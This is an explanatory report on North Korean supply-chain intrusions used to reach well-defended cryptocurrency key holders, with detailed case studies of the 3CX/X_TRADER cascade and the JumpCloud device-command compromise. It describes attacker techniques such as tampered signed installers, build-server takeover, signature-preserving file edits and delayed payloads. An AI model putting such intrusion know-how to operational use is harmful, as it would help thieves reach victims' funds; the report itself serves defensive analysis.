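# North Korean software supply-chain compromises as a route to well-defended key holders

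## How cryptocurrency keys are guarded and why attackers go through suppliers

Cryptocurrency is digital money. A network of computers, rather than a bank, keeps the public ledger (the blockchain) that records who controls it. Since about 2017, hackers working for the North Korean government have stolen cryptocurrency to raise money despite international sanctions. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, counted at least $2.8 billion in thefts between January 2024 and September 2025. In several of the largest thefts, the hackers broke into a company that supplied the victim with software or services, then used that access to reach the victim's money.

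Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, meaning an intrusion that reaches a victim through software or a service it already trusts. An organisation that attackers reach this way is a downstream victim. The North Korean cases include 3CX, which makes a business telephone program; JumpCloud, which manages logins and laptops for other companies; and Safe{Wallet}, the wallet service through which thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Attackers have also planted malicious code in free software packages that programmers download millions of times. Companies that develop AI depend on many of the same kinds of supplier, so the cases are relevant to them too.

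### What a private key does

A private key is a very large secret number. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, it is an integer *k* of up to 256 bits. The public key is *K* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on an elliptic curve. A computer can calculate *K* from *k* almost instantly, but no known method lets existing computers recover *k* from *K* in a practical amount of time. An address, roughly equivalent to an account number, is derived from *K*.

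To spend cryptocurrency, the holder writes a transaction stating the amount and the destination address, then uses the private key *k* to compute a signature over it. Every computer on the network can then check only that the signer knew *k* and that nobody has altered the transaction since. A thief can therefore spend the money by copying the key or by getting the rightful owner to sign the wrong transaction. A key holder, meaning a person or firm whose private keys can authorise transfers, has to protect both the secrecy of the key and the content of whatever it signs. Most safeguards in use are much better at protecting the key's secrecy than the content of what is signed.

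A cold wallet keeps the signing keys off networked computers. Exchanges hold most of their customers' funds this way and pay daily withdrawals from a hot wallet, which stays online. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes a warm wallet in between, connected to the internet but with more security than a hot one. Exchanges have to move money from cold storage to the online wallets periodically, and cold storage is exposed during these transfers. In the Bybit heist, staff thought they were approving such a transfer, and the Indian exchange WazirX also lost its money during one.

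Many firms keep each key in a hardware signing device, a small dedicated computer that generates the key and never releases it. An ordinary computer prepares the transaction and sends it to the device. The device displays the transaction, a person presses a button to approve it, and the device returns only the signature. Malware on the ordinary computer cannot read the key, but it can change what is sent for signature. A simple payment fits on the device's screen, where a careful person would notice a wrong address. An instruction to a smart contract (a program on the blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules) may appear there only as a string of characters. Approving a transaction whose real effect the device does not show in readable form is called blind signing.

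A multisignature wallet involves more people by requiring a set number of separate keys to approve each transfer. On Ethereum, the wallet is usually a smart contract. WazirX's wallet needed four signatures, three from its own representatives and one from Liminal, the custody company it had hired, but thieves still took about $230 million from it in July 2024. According to MSMT, investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three WazirX devices. Outside researchers have speculated that the signers approved a change to the wallet's contract while believing it was a token transfer. If they are right, the keys worked as designed. Requiring more signers guards against the theft of any one key, but it helps far less when all the signers rely on the same false description of the transaction.

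Mistakes of this sort are expensive because on-chain transfers are so hard to undo. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment can ask the receiving bank to hold it. Recorded Future's *Crypto Country* (2023) reports that $35 million of the $101 million in fraudulent transfers out of Bangladesh Bank was recovered. A blockchain has no such intermediary. Once the network has added a transaction to the ledger and built further entries on top, only the new holder's key can send the money back, unless the network's operators agree to rewrite the ledger's history. Investigators can still try to catch the funds as they pass through businesses able to freeze them. Wilson Center lists three such points: when the thieves swap into bitcoin, when they swap into a stablecoin (a token pegged to something like the dollar), and when they cash out at an exchange. It judges the window at each to be extremely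 small. MSMT reports that the thieves had cashed out all of the Bybit funds by September 2025.

Built-in withdrawal delays can keep thieves from cashing out. In March 2024, a probable North Korean developer inside Munchables, a blockchain game, took about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, and returned it the next day. The game's network, Blast, imposed a 14-day wait on withdrawals through its own bridge to other blockchains, and outside bridges carried no more than 3 ether at a time. The thieves had cashed out only $6,220 before the funds were returned.

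### Why a supplier is the easier way in

An attacker targeting a well-run cold wallet faces a key locked inside a device and several people who must each agree to use it, but a supplier may already be part of that arrangement. Cryptocurrency firms hire custody providers to store keys and run wallet software as an extra layer of protection in case their own systems fail. MSMT notes that an attack on the provider can yield the client's credentials and a way around transaction limits and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Suppliers also have many customers. In *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023*, written for the Google-owned security company Mandiant, Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues (2023) reported that North Korean groups were using suppliers to enter a broad set of networks and then pick out the ones that interested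 them.

Cryptocurrency firms generally defend their keys better than the rest of the company. Recorded Future describes many of them as start-ups with small staffs, and Wilson Center attributes much of the industry's trouble to a lack of basic cyber hygiene. Direct approaches still succeed. Radiant Capital, a lending platform, lost $50 million in October 2024 after an attacker posing as a former contractor sent one of its developers a file. The supplier route matters most where a firm has made its keys hard to reach any other way.

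How much power a supplier has depends on where its product sits. Attackers in the North Korean cases have used five positions.

One way to attack through a supplier is to use its signed installer. Software publishers sign their programs cryptographically, a practice called code signing, to show who released them, and operating systems give fewer warnings about programs with a recognised signature. An attacker who can sign as the publisher can get customers to run any code under a name they trust. The tampered trading program that let attackers into 3CX carried the signature of its real maker, Trading Technologies, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025).

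Attackers can also strike earlier in the process, in the build environment, which is the set of servers and automated jobs that turn source code into released software. The supplier unknowingly signs any code they insert there and ships it in every copy. At 3CX, the attackers reached the build environments for both the Windows and macOS versions.

An identity provider is a service that manages an organisation's logins and, in some products, its devices. To manage devices, it installs a program called an agent on each laptop, usually with administrator rights. The agent runs any command the provider's servers send. An attacker who controls those commands can run software on a customer's machines without deceiving any of its employees, which is why JumpCloud, an identity provider, was worth attacking.

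A customer's browser loads a vendor-hosted web interface from the vendor's servers at each visit, so a change to the page takes effect the next time the customer opens it, with nothing to install. If staff use the page to review transactions, an attacker who alters it controls both what they read and what their signing devices receive. The attackers got into Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account with stolen session tokens, which are temporary credentials that a service issues after login so that users don't have to log in again. Anyone holding a valid token can therefore get in without passing multifactor authentication.

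Package registries such as npm and PyPI are public stores from which developers download shared code. Anyone who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a new version and so put code on every machine that downloads it. Some packages run code during installation, before anyone uses them. Microsoft (2026) described two malicious versions of Axios that worked this way. Axios has over 70 million weekly downloads, and many projects accept its updates automatically.

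### From the supplier to the money

Though the positions differ, the intrusions share a sequence of five steps:

1. Enter a supplier.
2. Gain its trusted position.
3. Select customers.
4. Reach the key, or the approval.
5. Move the funds.

The theft from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, is one example. According to MSMT, a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn sent files to an employee of Ginco, which provided cold wallet storage, and had the employee open them as a pre-interview test. This compromised the employee's device and gave the attackers access to Ginco's internal network, and with it a trusted position between the exchange and its cold wallet. In May 2024, a few months after the first contact, they used that access to manipulate transaction requests from DMM Bitcoin and sent about $308 million to their own wallets. MSMT does not mention a stolen key, and the attackers needed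 only to have the transaction approved. In December, the exchange announced that it would close.

The third step varies most. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, and the attackers spread their malware widely before choosing whom to pursue. MITRE records that they concentrated their later work on victims in defence and cryptocurrency. The people who robbed Bybit seem to have chosen their target early. MSMT reports that one of them examined the address they would later target earlier in the month of the theft, and the code they placed on Safe{Wallet}'s page acted only on particular Bybit wallets. Such restraint helps attackers avoid detection, since malware that misbehaves for every customer soon attracts attention. It also leaves the downstream victim with little to notice before the fourth step, because everything earlier happens on the supplier's machines or looks like the supplier's ordinary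 work.

### The groups and their many names

Analysts group intrusions that they attribute to the same attackers into threat clusters. Each security company uses its own labels for these clusters. Three North Korean clusters matter for the supplier cases.

AppleJeus is named after malware that its operators hid in a fake cryptocurrency application in 2018. Mandiant attributes the 3CX intrusion to a cluster it tracks as UNC4736, which it says overlaps with public reporting on AppleJeus.

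TraderTraitor is the group behind the biggest thefts. MSMT calls it North Korea's most sophisticated cryptocurrency theft group and attributes about $2.58 billion of the $2.8 billion total to it. Mandiant attributed the JumpCloud intrusion to UNC4899, which it thought was likely the same group, and the FBI attributed the Bybit theft to TraderTraitor.

CryptoCore works on a smaller scale. The thefts MSMT lists under its name total roughly $82 million, although the accompanying text gives a figure of only "at least $33.5 million". Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group attributed the Axios compromise to CryptoCore, which they call UNC1069. Microsoft, which calls the group Sapphire Sleet, made the same attribution.

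| Cluster | Google and Mandiant label | Other labels that overlap | Supplier intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppleJeus | UNC4736 | Citrine Sleet, Gleaming Pisces, GOLDEN CHOLLIMA | 3CX |
| TraderTraitor | UNC4899 | Jade Sleet, Slow Pisces, PUKCHONG, PRESSURE CHOLLIMA | JumpCloud, Safe{Wallet} |
| CryptoCore | UNC1069 | Sapphire Sleet, BlueNoroff, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, Alluring Pisces | Axios |

The table's rows suggest closer matches between group names than the evidence supports. Barnhart and colleagues warn that two companies' labels are unlikely to match exactly, because the companies see different intrusions and analyse them differently. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, treats Slow Pisces, Jade Sleet and TraderTraitor as one group. The two CHOLLIMA labels for AppleJeus and TraderTraitor date from January 2026, when CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries*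 (2026) divided what the company had tracked as a single group. The table matches these labels to the other names by the malware each group uses.

APT38, an older label for North Korean hackers who rob banks, causes the most confusion. AhnLab's *June 2026 Threat Trend Report on APT Groups* (2026) equates it with Sapphire Sleet. The Hacker News (2026) treats it as another name for BlueNoroff and calls Sapphire Sleet an offshoot of that group, whereas Microsoft lists BlueNoroff as a name that overlaps with Sapphire Sleet. Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya (2026), in *Beyond Lazarus*, argue that APT38 has probably split into CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, both of which are in the table. They also divide "Lazarus", the name newspapers tend to use for all of this activity, into six clusters.

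Attribution rests on several kinds of evidence of unequal strength. Larsen's *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack* cites an updated version of a backdoor that the group had used before and overlaps in the servers that controlled it. Microsoft traced the account that created the malicious add-on package to the group's infrastructure. It also noted that the control server was at a hosting company the group often uses, which would prove little by itself because anyone can rent servers there. CrowdStrike also points to the choice of targets, the pace of operations and how the malware evolved over years, and cites public reporting that links further thefts through reused cryptocurrency wallets. A shared wallet is strong evidence that the proceeds went to the same people, but they might be launderers who serve more than one team.

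Malware is limited evidence of which North Korean group carried out an attack, because the groups share it. CrowdStrike notes that two of the three groups it tracks have reportedly used the same advanced tool, FudModule. Barnhart and colleagues suspect that operators from different units work in the same place and perhaps at the same computers. The team behind an attack is therefore harder to identify than the country. MSMT's report, for example, attributes the $55 million theft from the Turkish exchange BTCTurk in June 2024 to TraderTraitor in a table, but later cites a private company that blames North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

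## How a retired trading program led to the compromise of 3CX

The 3CX intrusion started with X_TRADER, a program that banks and their clients used to trade futures. Its maker, the Chicago company Trading Technologies, began telling customers in September 2018 that it would retire the program, and did so in April 2020. The installer was still on the company's website in 2022, and by then attackers had put malware in it. A 3CX employee installed the infected program on a personal computer. The attackers used that computer to get into 3CX's network and eventually took over the machines that built 3CX's software.

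This was a cascading compromise, in which one supply-chain compromise made another possible at a second supplier. 3CX hired Mandiant to investigate. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant's consulting group, said Mandiant had never before found concrete evidence of such a case, according to Kim Zetter's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* in Zero Day. Mandiant knew much less about the first break-in, at Trading Technologies, than about the second. Carmakal could not say when the attackers had entered Trading Technologies, and Mandiant told the company about its tampered program only on 11 April 2023.

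### The tampered installer

Most of the dates for this stage come from Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. The attackers broke into Trading Technologies sometime in 2021. In November they used the company's digital certificate to sign altered copies of X_TRADER. A tampered installer appeared on the company's website soon afterwards and stayed there until August 2022. Trading Technologies later counted 97 people who had downloaded it, all between 1 November 2021 and 26 July 2022.

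How the attackers altered and signed the program is unclear. Trading Technologies had switched off the servers that ran X_TRADER when it retired the product, and a spokesperson told Zero Day that the company could not simply go back and look at them.

The tampered installer could have been found as early as February 2022, when Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, discovered that North Korean hackers had hidden code on the Trading Technologies website to attack visitors' browsers. MITRE records that the code exploited a flaw in Chrome. Google's team apparently didn't know that the same site was also offering the installer, which stayed up for another six months.

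According to Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe*, the installer put a genuine X_TRADER program on the computer and had it load two malicious files. One contained VEILEDSIGNAL, a backdoor, which gives an outsider continuing remote access. VEILEDSIGNAL could run inside Chrome, Firefox or Edge, and it got its instructions from a page on Trading Technologies' own website. Anyone watching the network traffic would probably have seen only a browser visiting a financial software company's website.

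### From a personal computer to the build servers

3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports that VEILEDSIGNAL gave the attackers administrator-level access to the employee's computer, and Mandiant believes they stole the employee's 3CX login from it. Two days after infecting the computer, they used that login to enter 3CX through its VPN, an encrypted connection that lets staff reach a company's network from outside. This was the earliest trace of them Mandiant found at 3CX. The connection would have looked like an employee working remotely, and the infected computer did not belong to 3CX. Zero Day reports that the stolen login had administrator rights on 3CX's systems.

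The attackers then moved from machine to machine, collecting more logins. They used Fast Reverse Proxy, a publicly available tool for reaching computers behind a firewall, and gave it the file name of Microsoft's antivirus program. Eventually they reached the build environments for the Windows and macOS versions of 3CX's desktop app.

On the Windows side they installed a launcher called TAXHAUL and a downloader called COLDCAT, which ran with full system privileges. 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* explains that TAXHAUL's hidden code could be decrypted only on the machine it had infected, because each machine had a different encryption key. Mandiant thought the attackers probably chose this design to make analysis slower and more expensive. On the macOS build server they used a backdoor called POOLRAT.

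Published accounts differ on when the employee downloaded X_TRADER. Vumetric's *An earlier supply chain attack led to the 3CX supply chain attack* (2023), an excerpt from the technology news site The Register, puts the download in 2023. That cannot be right, since Trading Technologies no longer had the file on its site by then and 3CX dates the installation to 2022. The excerpt also quotes Carmakal as saying the attackers distributed the tampered 3CX software in 2023, so the writer may have confused the two events.

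April 2022 is the best estimate of when the 3CX employee downloaded X_TRADER. CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain* attributes that month to Mandiant, though it says only that the employee "apparently" downloaded the program then, and SiliconANGLE (2023) gives the same month for the installation. MITRE's dating also fits, because it puts the browser attack, which took place in February, two months before the website was known to deliver a tampered X_TRADER. The site had been offering the file since November, so April may be the first delivery that Mandiant could confirm. Zero Day, however, reported in the same week that Mandiant did not know the exact date.

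MITRE dates the campaign later, from November 2022, and ESET (2023) inferred from preparations in December that the attackers already had a foothold at 3CX late that year. Neither date rules out a first login in April, because intruders can be inside a network for months before they do anything outsiders can see. If April is correct, the attackers had about nine months to find and take over the build environments before the first tampered release, and nearly a year before anyone exposed them.

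### The tampered releases

Accounts also give different dates for the first tampered 3CX release, mainly because the Mac and Windows versions came out at different times. 3CX identified four affected Mac versions and two Windows versions. The oldest was a Mac version from an earlier round of updates than the rest. ESET found that the tampered Mac app was signed in late January 2023, and first saw it on 14 February. A Windows copy was signed on 3 March, according to BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack*.

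Mac users therefore had a tampered version by mid-February at the latest, and Windows users probably got one in March. Zero Day's timeline puts the release in March, which seems right only for Windows. Huntress, a security company, wrote that the malicious updates were first seen on 22 March, but that was the day customers began reporting alerts, nearly three weeks after the Windows version was signed.

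The tampered app still worked as a telephone program, but it also loaded an altered library (a file of shared code) that unpacked hidden instructions, which did nothing at first. Huntress found a seven-day delay in the code it examined, while MITRE describes a random delay of one to four weeks. A customer who tested the update on a few machines for several days before installing it everywhere would have seen nothing wrong.

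After the delay, the malware downloaded icon images from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The attackers had hidden the addresses of their control servers inside these images. The malware contacted one of the servers and downloaded a program that collected details of the computer and its browser history. The attackers could then use this information to decide which machines to focus on. Browser history, for example, can show that someone regularly logs in to a cryptocurrency exchange or wallet service.

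### Why valid signatures did not help

A publisher signs a file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The signature comes with a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the publisher's name. As with a cryptocurrency transaction, a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the key signed the file and that the signed content has not changed since. It is not evidence that the file is safe or that the signer was entitled to use the key.

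It is unknown how the attackers obtained a valid signature at Trading Technologies. They may have stolen the signing key, or they may have used the company's own servers to build and sign the altered program. Zero Day points out that, in the second case, it is hard to see how the company could have failed to notice its servers building a product it had dropped more than a year earlier.

The attackers controlled 3CX's build environment, so they could add their code before the company signed the app. The Windows copy that BleepingComputer described was signed with a legitimate 3CX certificate, so a customer who checked the publisher's name would have found the correct one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also warned of malicious activity from "legitimately signed" copies of the app.

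MITRE also records that the attackers used SigFlip, a tool that adds code to a signed Windows file without invalidating the signature. This is possible because Windows leaves part of the file out of the hash. A valid signature therefore does not guarantee that a file is unchanged since it was signed, although the attackers did not need SigFlip to get 3CX's signature on their code.

A publisher that learns of misuse can ask the issuing authority to revoke the certificate, so that computers stop accepting it. The Trading Technologies certificate had expired by April 2023, but nobody had revoked it. Expiry is a weaker safeguard because Windows generally still accepts an old signature if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made while the certificate was valid.

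### The alerts and the delay

Security programs that monitor what software does on a computer were more useful than the signature checks. On 22 March 2023 a customer posted on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne, one such program, was flagging the desktop app, and asked whether other vendors' products were too. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, reported that the support team knew of the alerts for a week without acting. Customers also reported warnings from other companies' products, including those of CrowdStrike, ESET and Palo Alto Networks.

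TechTarget reported that 3CX's forum moderators told customers to take the matter up with SentinelOne. One customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne itself and settle the question for everyone. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, a 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call them all.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said staff had submitted the app to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many antivirus programs, and that none of them had flagged it. They tried again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). Galea told CyberScoop that security programs often flag internet telephone apps by mistake, and admitted that "we didn't take it that seriously" (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling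 potential supply chain cyberattack*).

False alarms are common enough that Galea's explanation is believable, but VirusTotal was a poor way to check the app. It is good at finding files that antivirus companies already recognise as malicious, but much less reliable with new malware, particularly when the malicious part is encrypted and inactive inside an app signed by a known company. Running the same test again added little. The alerts were better evidence because they came from several companies' products on customers' computers. Only 3CX could compare the released app with its source code or inspect the servers that had built it.

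On 21 March Kaspersky began investigating a file that later turned out to be connected with the attack. On 29 March an engineer at CrowdStrike described the compromise on Reddit, and CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sophos published warnings the same day. Galea wrote on the forum that the problem had been reported to 3CX that evening, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. Customers had already been posting about the alerts for a week, though his account may be true of the detailed findings.

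3CX confirmed the compromise on 30 March. It initially blamed a bundled library, which might have pointed to another supplier, but Mandiant later traced the problem to 3CX's own build environments. By 30 March, most of the domains the malware contacted were offline and the GitHub repository holding the icon files was closed, which cut off copies that had not yet become active. The malware stayed inactive for at least seven days after installation, so anyone who installed the app after 22 March should have escaped the later stages. If 3CX had acted on the first alerts, it might have spared customers whose copies became active during the following week.

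### How many victims there were

When the attackers moved from X_TRADER to 3CX, they exposed far more organisations, but they chose to pursue only a handful of them.

| Stage | Known number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| People who downloaded the tampered X_TRADER | 97 | Trading Technologies, in Zero Day |
| Organisations infected through X_TRADER, besides 3CX | At least 4 | Symantec |
| Organisations using 3CX's products | More than 600,000 | 3CX, in ESET |
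| Customers who downloaded the tampered 3CX app | Unknown, possibly hundreds of thousands | Galea, in CyberScoop |
| Machines with the Gopuram backdoor | Fewer than 10 | Kaspersky |

Two of the four organisations Symantec found were in the energy sector, one in the United States and one in Europe, and the other two were involved in financial trading. Symantec did not know whether the attackers had used the malware on their systems. All four infections date from September to November 2022, after the last download Trading Technologies recorded. Zero Day suggests that these organisations may have waited a month or more to install the program. Since 97 people downloaded it and only five infected organisations are publicly known, there may well be others.

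The 600,000 figure is 3CX's total number of customers, which is much larger than the number of victims. Many customers used the phone system through a web browser or a mobile app and may never have had the desktop program. Mandiant could not say how many customers downloaded the tampered version. Galea thought hundreds of thousands probably had, while 3CX said that the "vast majority of systems" had never been infected. Both statements can be true, because 3CX was describing machines where the malicious files were present but inactive.

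After the first round of data collection, the attackers installed a backdoor called Gopuram on selected machines. It let them read and change files, run programs and load further tools. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* reports that the attackers were specifically interested in cryptocurrency companies and that Gopuram was on fewer than ten machines. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korea Hacking Cryptocurrency Sites with 3CX Exploit* pointed out that this count covers only what Kaspersky could observe, so the true number could be higher.

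Gopuram also helped investigators decide who was responsible. Kaspersky had found it in 2020 at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia, on the same machine as AppleJeus malware. Kaspersky attributed the 3CX campaign to Lazarus, the broad label for North Korean hackers, with medium to high confidence. ESET made the same attribution with high confidence because a Linux backdoor, which North Korean hackers had apparently sent out with a fake job offer from the bank HSBC, used a domain that Mandiant had already linked to the malware inside 3CX.

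A small yield can still justify this kind of attack. Ben Read, then head of cyber-espionage analysis at Mandiant, gave CyberScoop a hypothetical example in which 5% of victims have something worth stealing. Attackers who break into 20 organisations would find one worth robbing, and those who break into 100 would find five (CyberScoop quotes him as saying 20 rather than five, presumably a slip). A larger pool of victims mainly adds the work of sorting through them, and the 3CX malware did much of that automatically.

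It is unclear whether the attackers made any money. When Mandiant published its findings in April 2023, Read said the company had not yet seen them profit directly from the intrusions, and Zero Day found no evidence of stolen cryptocurrency. No later report of a theft has come to light. MITRE's entry on the campaign, revised in October 2025, does not list financial theft among the attackers' actions, although its catalogue has a category for it. This is only modest evidence that no theft occurred, because a company robbed months later might not have connected the loss with its telephone software, or might have kept quiet about it.

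### Whether Trading Technologies was a supplier

Trading Technologies objected to Mandiant's description of the X_TRADER compromise as a supply-chain attack. A spokesperson told Zero Day that the company had no relationship with 3CX and had never supplied it with software. X_TRADER was a specialist product for institutions and required a Trading Technologies account, and customers had received notices about its retirement for 18 months. The company said it did not know why a 3CX employee would have wanted the program, and Mandiant did not know either.

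Trading Technologies is right that it was not one of 3CX's suppliers. The Record's *Mandiant* defines a software supply-chain attack as one that reaches a victim through a trusted third party already present in its network, and nothing suggests that Trading Technologies was present in 3CX's. A careful security review of every company 3CX bought from would therefore have missed Trading Technologies.

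The objection is a less convincing account of what happened to X_TRADER. The attackers altered a real product, signed it in its maker's name and distributed it from its maker's website. The people who downloaded it were relying on Trading Technologies whether or not their employers were customers, and the two financial trading organisations that Symantec found may have been past customers. Retiring a product does little to protect the public while its installer is still available under the company's name. The spokesperson also said that the company had stopped hosting the program after early 2020, but this contradicts the company's own count of 97 downloads from November 2021 onwards.

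X_TRADER was therefore a supply-chain compromise for the people who installed it, one of whom was an employee with a login to 3CX. The attackers may have been hoping to reach traders and only later realised that they had reached a software company with a huge customer base. They may instead have steered the employee towards the program, but no public evidence shows that they did. Either way, 3CX's best chance to stop them was to limit what a single employee's login could reach inside its network.

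### What 3CX changed afterwards

3CX released a cleaned-up version of its desktop app within about a day but warned that it could not guarantee the new version's safety after so little time. It told customers to uninstall the desktop app and use the browser version while it prepared a rebuilt app with a new signing certificate.

In April 2023, 3CX announced a seven-step security plan called EFTA, after the Greek word for seven. The most relevant step was rebuilding its network, starting with an isolated build environment. 3CX also promised stricter access controls, new monitoring software on its computers and round-the-clock monitoring by outside specialists. These measures address the route the attackers took from the VPN to the build servers. The plan has no specific rule about employees using their own computers for work, although the stricter access controls could cover that.

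3CX said it would scan code before each change and was evaluating tools to detect modifications to its releases. It also arranged regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and created a network and security department whose head reports to the chief executive. Other steps addressed product weaknesses that had no known part in the intrusion, such as including passwords in welcome emails.

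ReversingLabs, a security company that helped with the work, later wrote that 3CX had overhauled its development process to prioritize the integrity of its releases. ReversingLabs sells software for checking releases, so its account is also advertising.

3CX acknowledged that its handling of alerts had "needed significant improvement". It set up a forum for security warnings that staff monitor day and night, and said it would publicly mark each report as under review, a false positive or confirmed. Under the new procedure, staff pass reports on within the company rather than leaving customers to resolve them alone. Customers must still contact their antivirus vendor first, as 3CX's moderators had told them to do in March.

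## How JumpCloud's device commands were turned on its customers

In June 2023, less than three months after the 3CX compromise became public, North Korean hackers broke into JumpCloud, an identity provider in Colorado. They used its normal system for sending instructions to customers' computers to put malware on fewer than ten machines at fewer than five organisations, without altering JumpCloud's software. Phan (2023), JumpCloud's chief information security officer, gave the fullest account that September in *June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*, which corrects several dates that news reports had taken from his first statement.

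### What JumpCloud's agent can do

Many technology companies, including AI developers, use an identity provider such as JumpCloud to manage their logins and laptops. Customers install JumpCloud's agent on each machine they want to manage, and administrators can then send those machines commands, which are scripts that the agent runs. JumpCloud suggests using commands to deploy files, schedule maintenance and install software, including on many machines at once. According to JumpCloud's *Create a Command*, administrators can run commands on all their organisation's devices by default.

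These scripts can run with very high privileges. On Windows, the agent runs them under the System account, which has almost complete control of the computer. On a Mac, the administrator chooses the account. *JumpCloud*, SonicWall's guide to installing its product this way, tells administrators to choose root, the most powerful account on the machine. JumpCloud's instructions are more recent than the intrusion, so some settings may have been different in 2023.

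Because the agent already had these rights, the attackers did not need to find a flaw in customers' computers. In June 2023 the agent ran instructions that they had written into JumpCloud's database. Evidently nothing on those computers checked whether the customers' own administrators had issued the instructions.

### From one engineer to the command database

On 20 June, the attackers got a JumpCloud software engineer to download malicious code onto a company computer. Phan calls this spear-phishing, meaning a deceptive message aimed at a particular person, but doesn't describe the message. The attackers also tried to phish other engineers and developers, but JumpCloud found no evidence that they compromised anyone else.

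UNC4899, the cluster Mandiant blames for the JumpCloud compromise, continued to approach employees directly. The Hacker News (2025) describes two later cases in which the group offered people freelance programming work over LinkedIn and Telegram, then persuaded them to run malicious software on their workstations.

The attackers used the engineer's computer to gain a developer's access to JumpCloud. On 22 June they moved to other systems and scheduled jobs in the company's container orchestration system, which starts programs and distributes them across servers. JumpCloud's security tools raised an alert about the engineer's account at 02:21 UTC the next day. Staff revoked the account's access and replaced the credentials they knew the attackers could use.

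That did not stop the attack. On 27 June, JumpCloud noticed that someone had used developer access to run a job in the orchestration system. The same day, the attackers inserted records into JumpCloud's database to make particular customers' devices download malware. The timing suggests that the job inserted the records, though Phan does not say so.

The attackers may have scheduled the job before they lost the engineer's account, since revoking a login does not necessarily cancel jobs already created with it. They may also have kept another credential. Phan acknowledges that developers' access to static credentials, which stay valid until someone changes them, contributed to the incident.

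JumpCloud rebuilt the affected servers, stopped releasing new code, and brought in CrowdStrike and law enforcement. It also checked its source code and released programs and found that nobody had tampered with them. Staff rebuilt the last affected system on 4 July. They found the malicious instructions in the database the next day. Until then, they had seen no evidence that the attackers had reached any customers.

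### When JumpCloud knew and when it told customers

| Date in 2023 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June | The attackers compromise an engineer's computer |
| 22 June | They reach other JumpCloud systems and schedule jobs |
| 23 June, 02:21 | JumpCloud receives its first alert and revokes the account's access |
| 27 June | The attackers insert commands for customers' devices |
| 5 July, 03:35 | JumpCloud discovers the commands, then contacts the affected customers |
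| 5 July, 23:11 | It starts replacing all customers' administrator API keys |
| 12 July | It publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | It attributes the intrusion to North Korea |

In his first statement, *Incident Details*, Phan (2023) dated the phishing to 22 June and the discovery to 27 June. The dates given in September are more reliable because JumpCloud had finished its investigation by then. By those dates, the company detected the attackers after three days rather than five, and had a warning four days before they sent anything to a customer's computer.

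JumpCloud notified the affected customers on 5 July, eight days after the attackers inserted the commands. Other customers learned only that their API keys, the secrets that let one program log in to another, had stopped working. JumpCloud blamed an "ongoing incident" and did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked for details. SecurityWeek noted that JumpCloud's status pages did not mention the incident. TechTarget later questioned why the notice had not said that JumpCloud had confirmed a breach.

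JumpCloud replaced the keys in case the attackers had copied them, but found no sign that they had. New keys could not remove malware from a customer's laptop or block commands that someone had inserted inside JumpCloud. Customers had to update every connection that used an old key, without knowing what else to check.

If JumpCloud counted the victims correctly, the week without an explanation probably did the other customers little harm, though they could not have known that at the time. The count depends on JumpCloud's own audit of its database, and Phan expressed "extremely high confidence" in that audit.

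### How few customers the attackers chose

Phan says JumpCloud had more than 200,000 customer organisations. Dark Reading's *North Korean Attackers Targeted Crypto Companies in JumpCloud Breach* (2023) cites over 180,000, from the company's website. "Fewer than five" victims means at most four, or about one customer in 45,000 on the lower figure. TechInformed reported that JumpCloud had more than 5,000 paying customers. Even if all the victims were paying customers, the attackers chose fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

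The JumpCloud attackers could choose their targets before sending malware, because a service that manages devices has to keep records of who owns them. Phan does not explain how they chose. At 3CX, by contrast, the attackers sent malware to everyone who installed the tampered app and sorted through the victims afterwards.

The victims were probably connected to cryptocurrency. Crypto News Australia's *North Korea hackers breached US IT company* cites two people familiar with the matter who said the targeted clients were cryptocurrency companies. Mandiant, which investigated the breach at one victim, described that victim only as a US software company. A firm that makes software for the cryptocurrency industry would fit both descriptions, but JumpCloud declined to name the victims, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

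### Four Macs at a software company

The software company had four of the affected devices, nearly half of the total if JumpCloud's count is right. All four were Macs running recent versions of macOS. According to The Hacker News (2023), JumpCloud's agent ran a short script on 27 June that downloaded a backdoor called FULLHOUSE.DOORED. The attackers used the backdoor to install other malware, including STRATOFEAR and TIEDYE. STRATOFEAR collected information about the computer and could load extra components, while TIEDYE could run commands and download further programs.

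According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandiant found that the attackers installed additional backdoors within 24 hours of getting in and altered the Macs' settings files to keep their access. They also deleted the initial malware and the second-stage backdoors. JumpCloud did not discover the malicious commands until about a week later, which gave the attackers time to look around.

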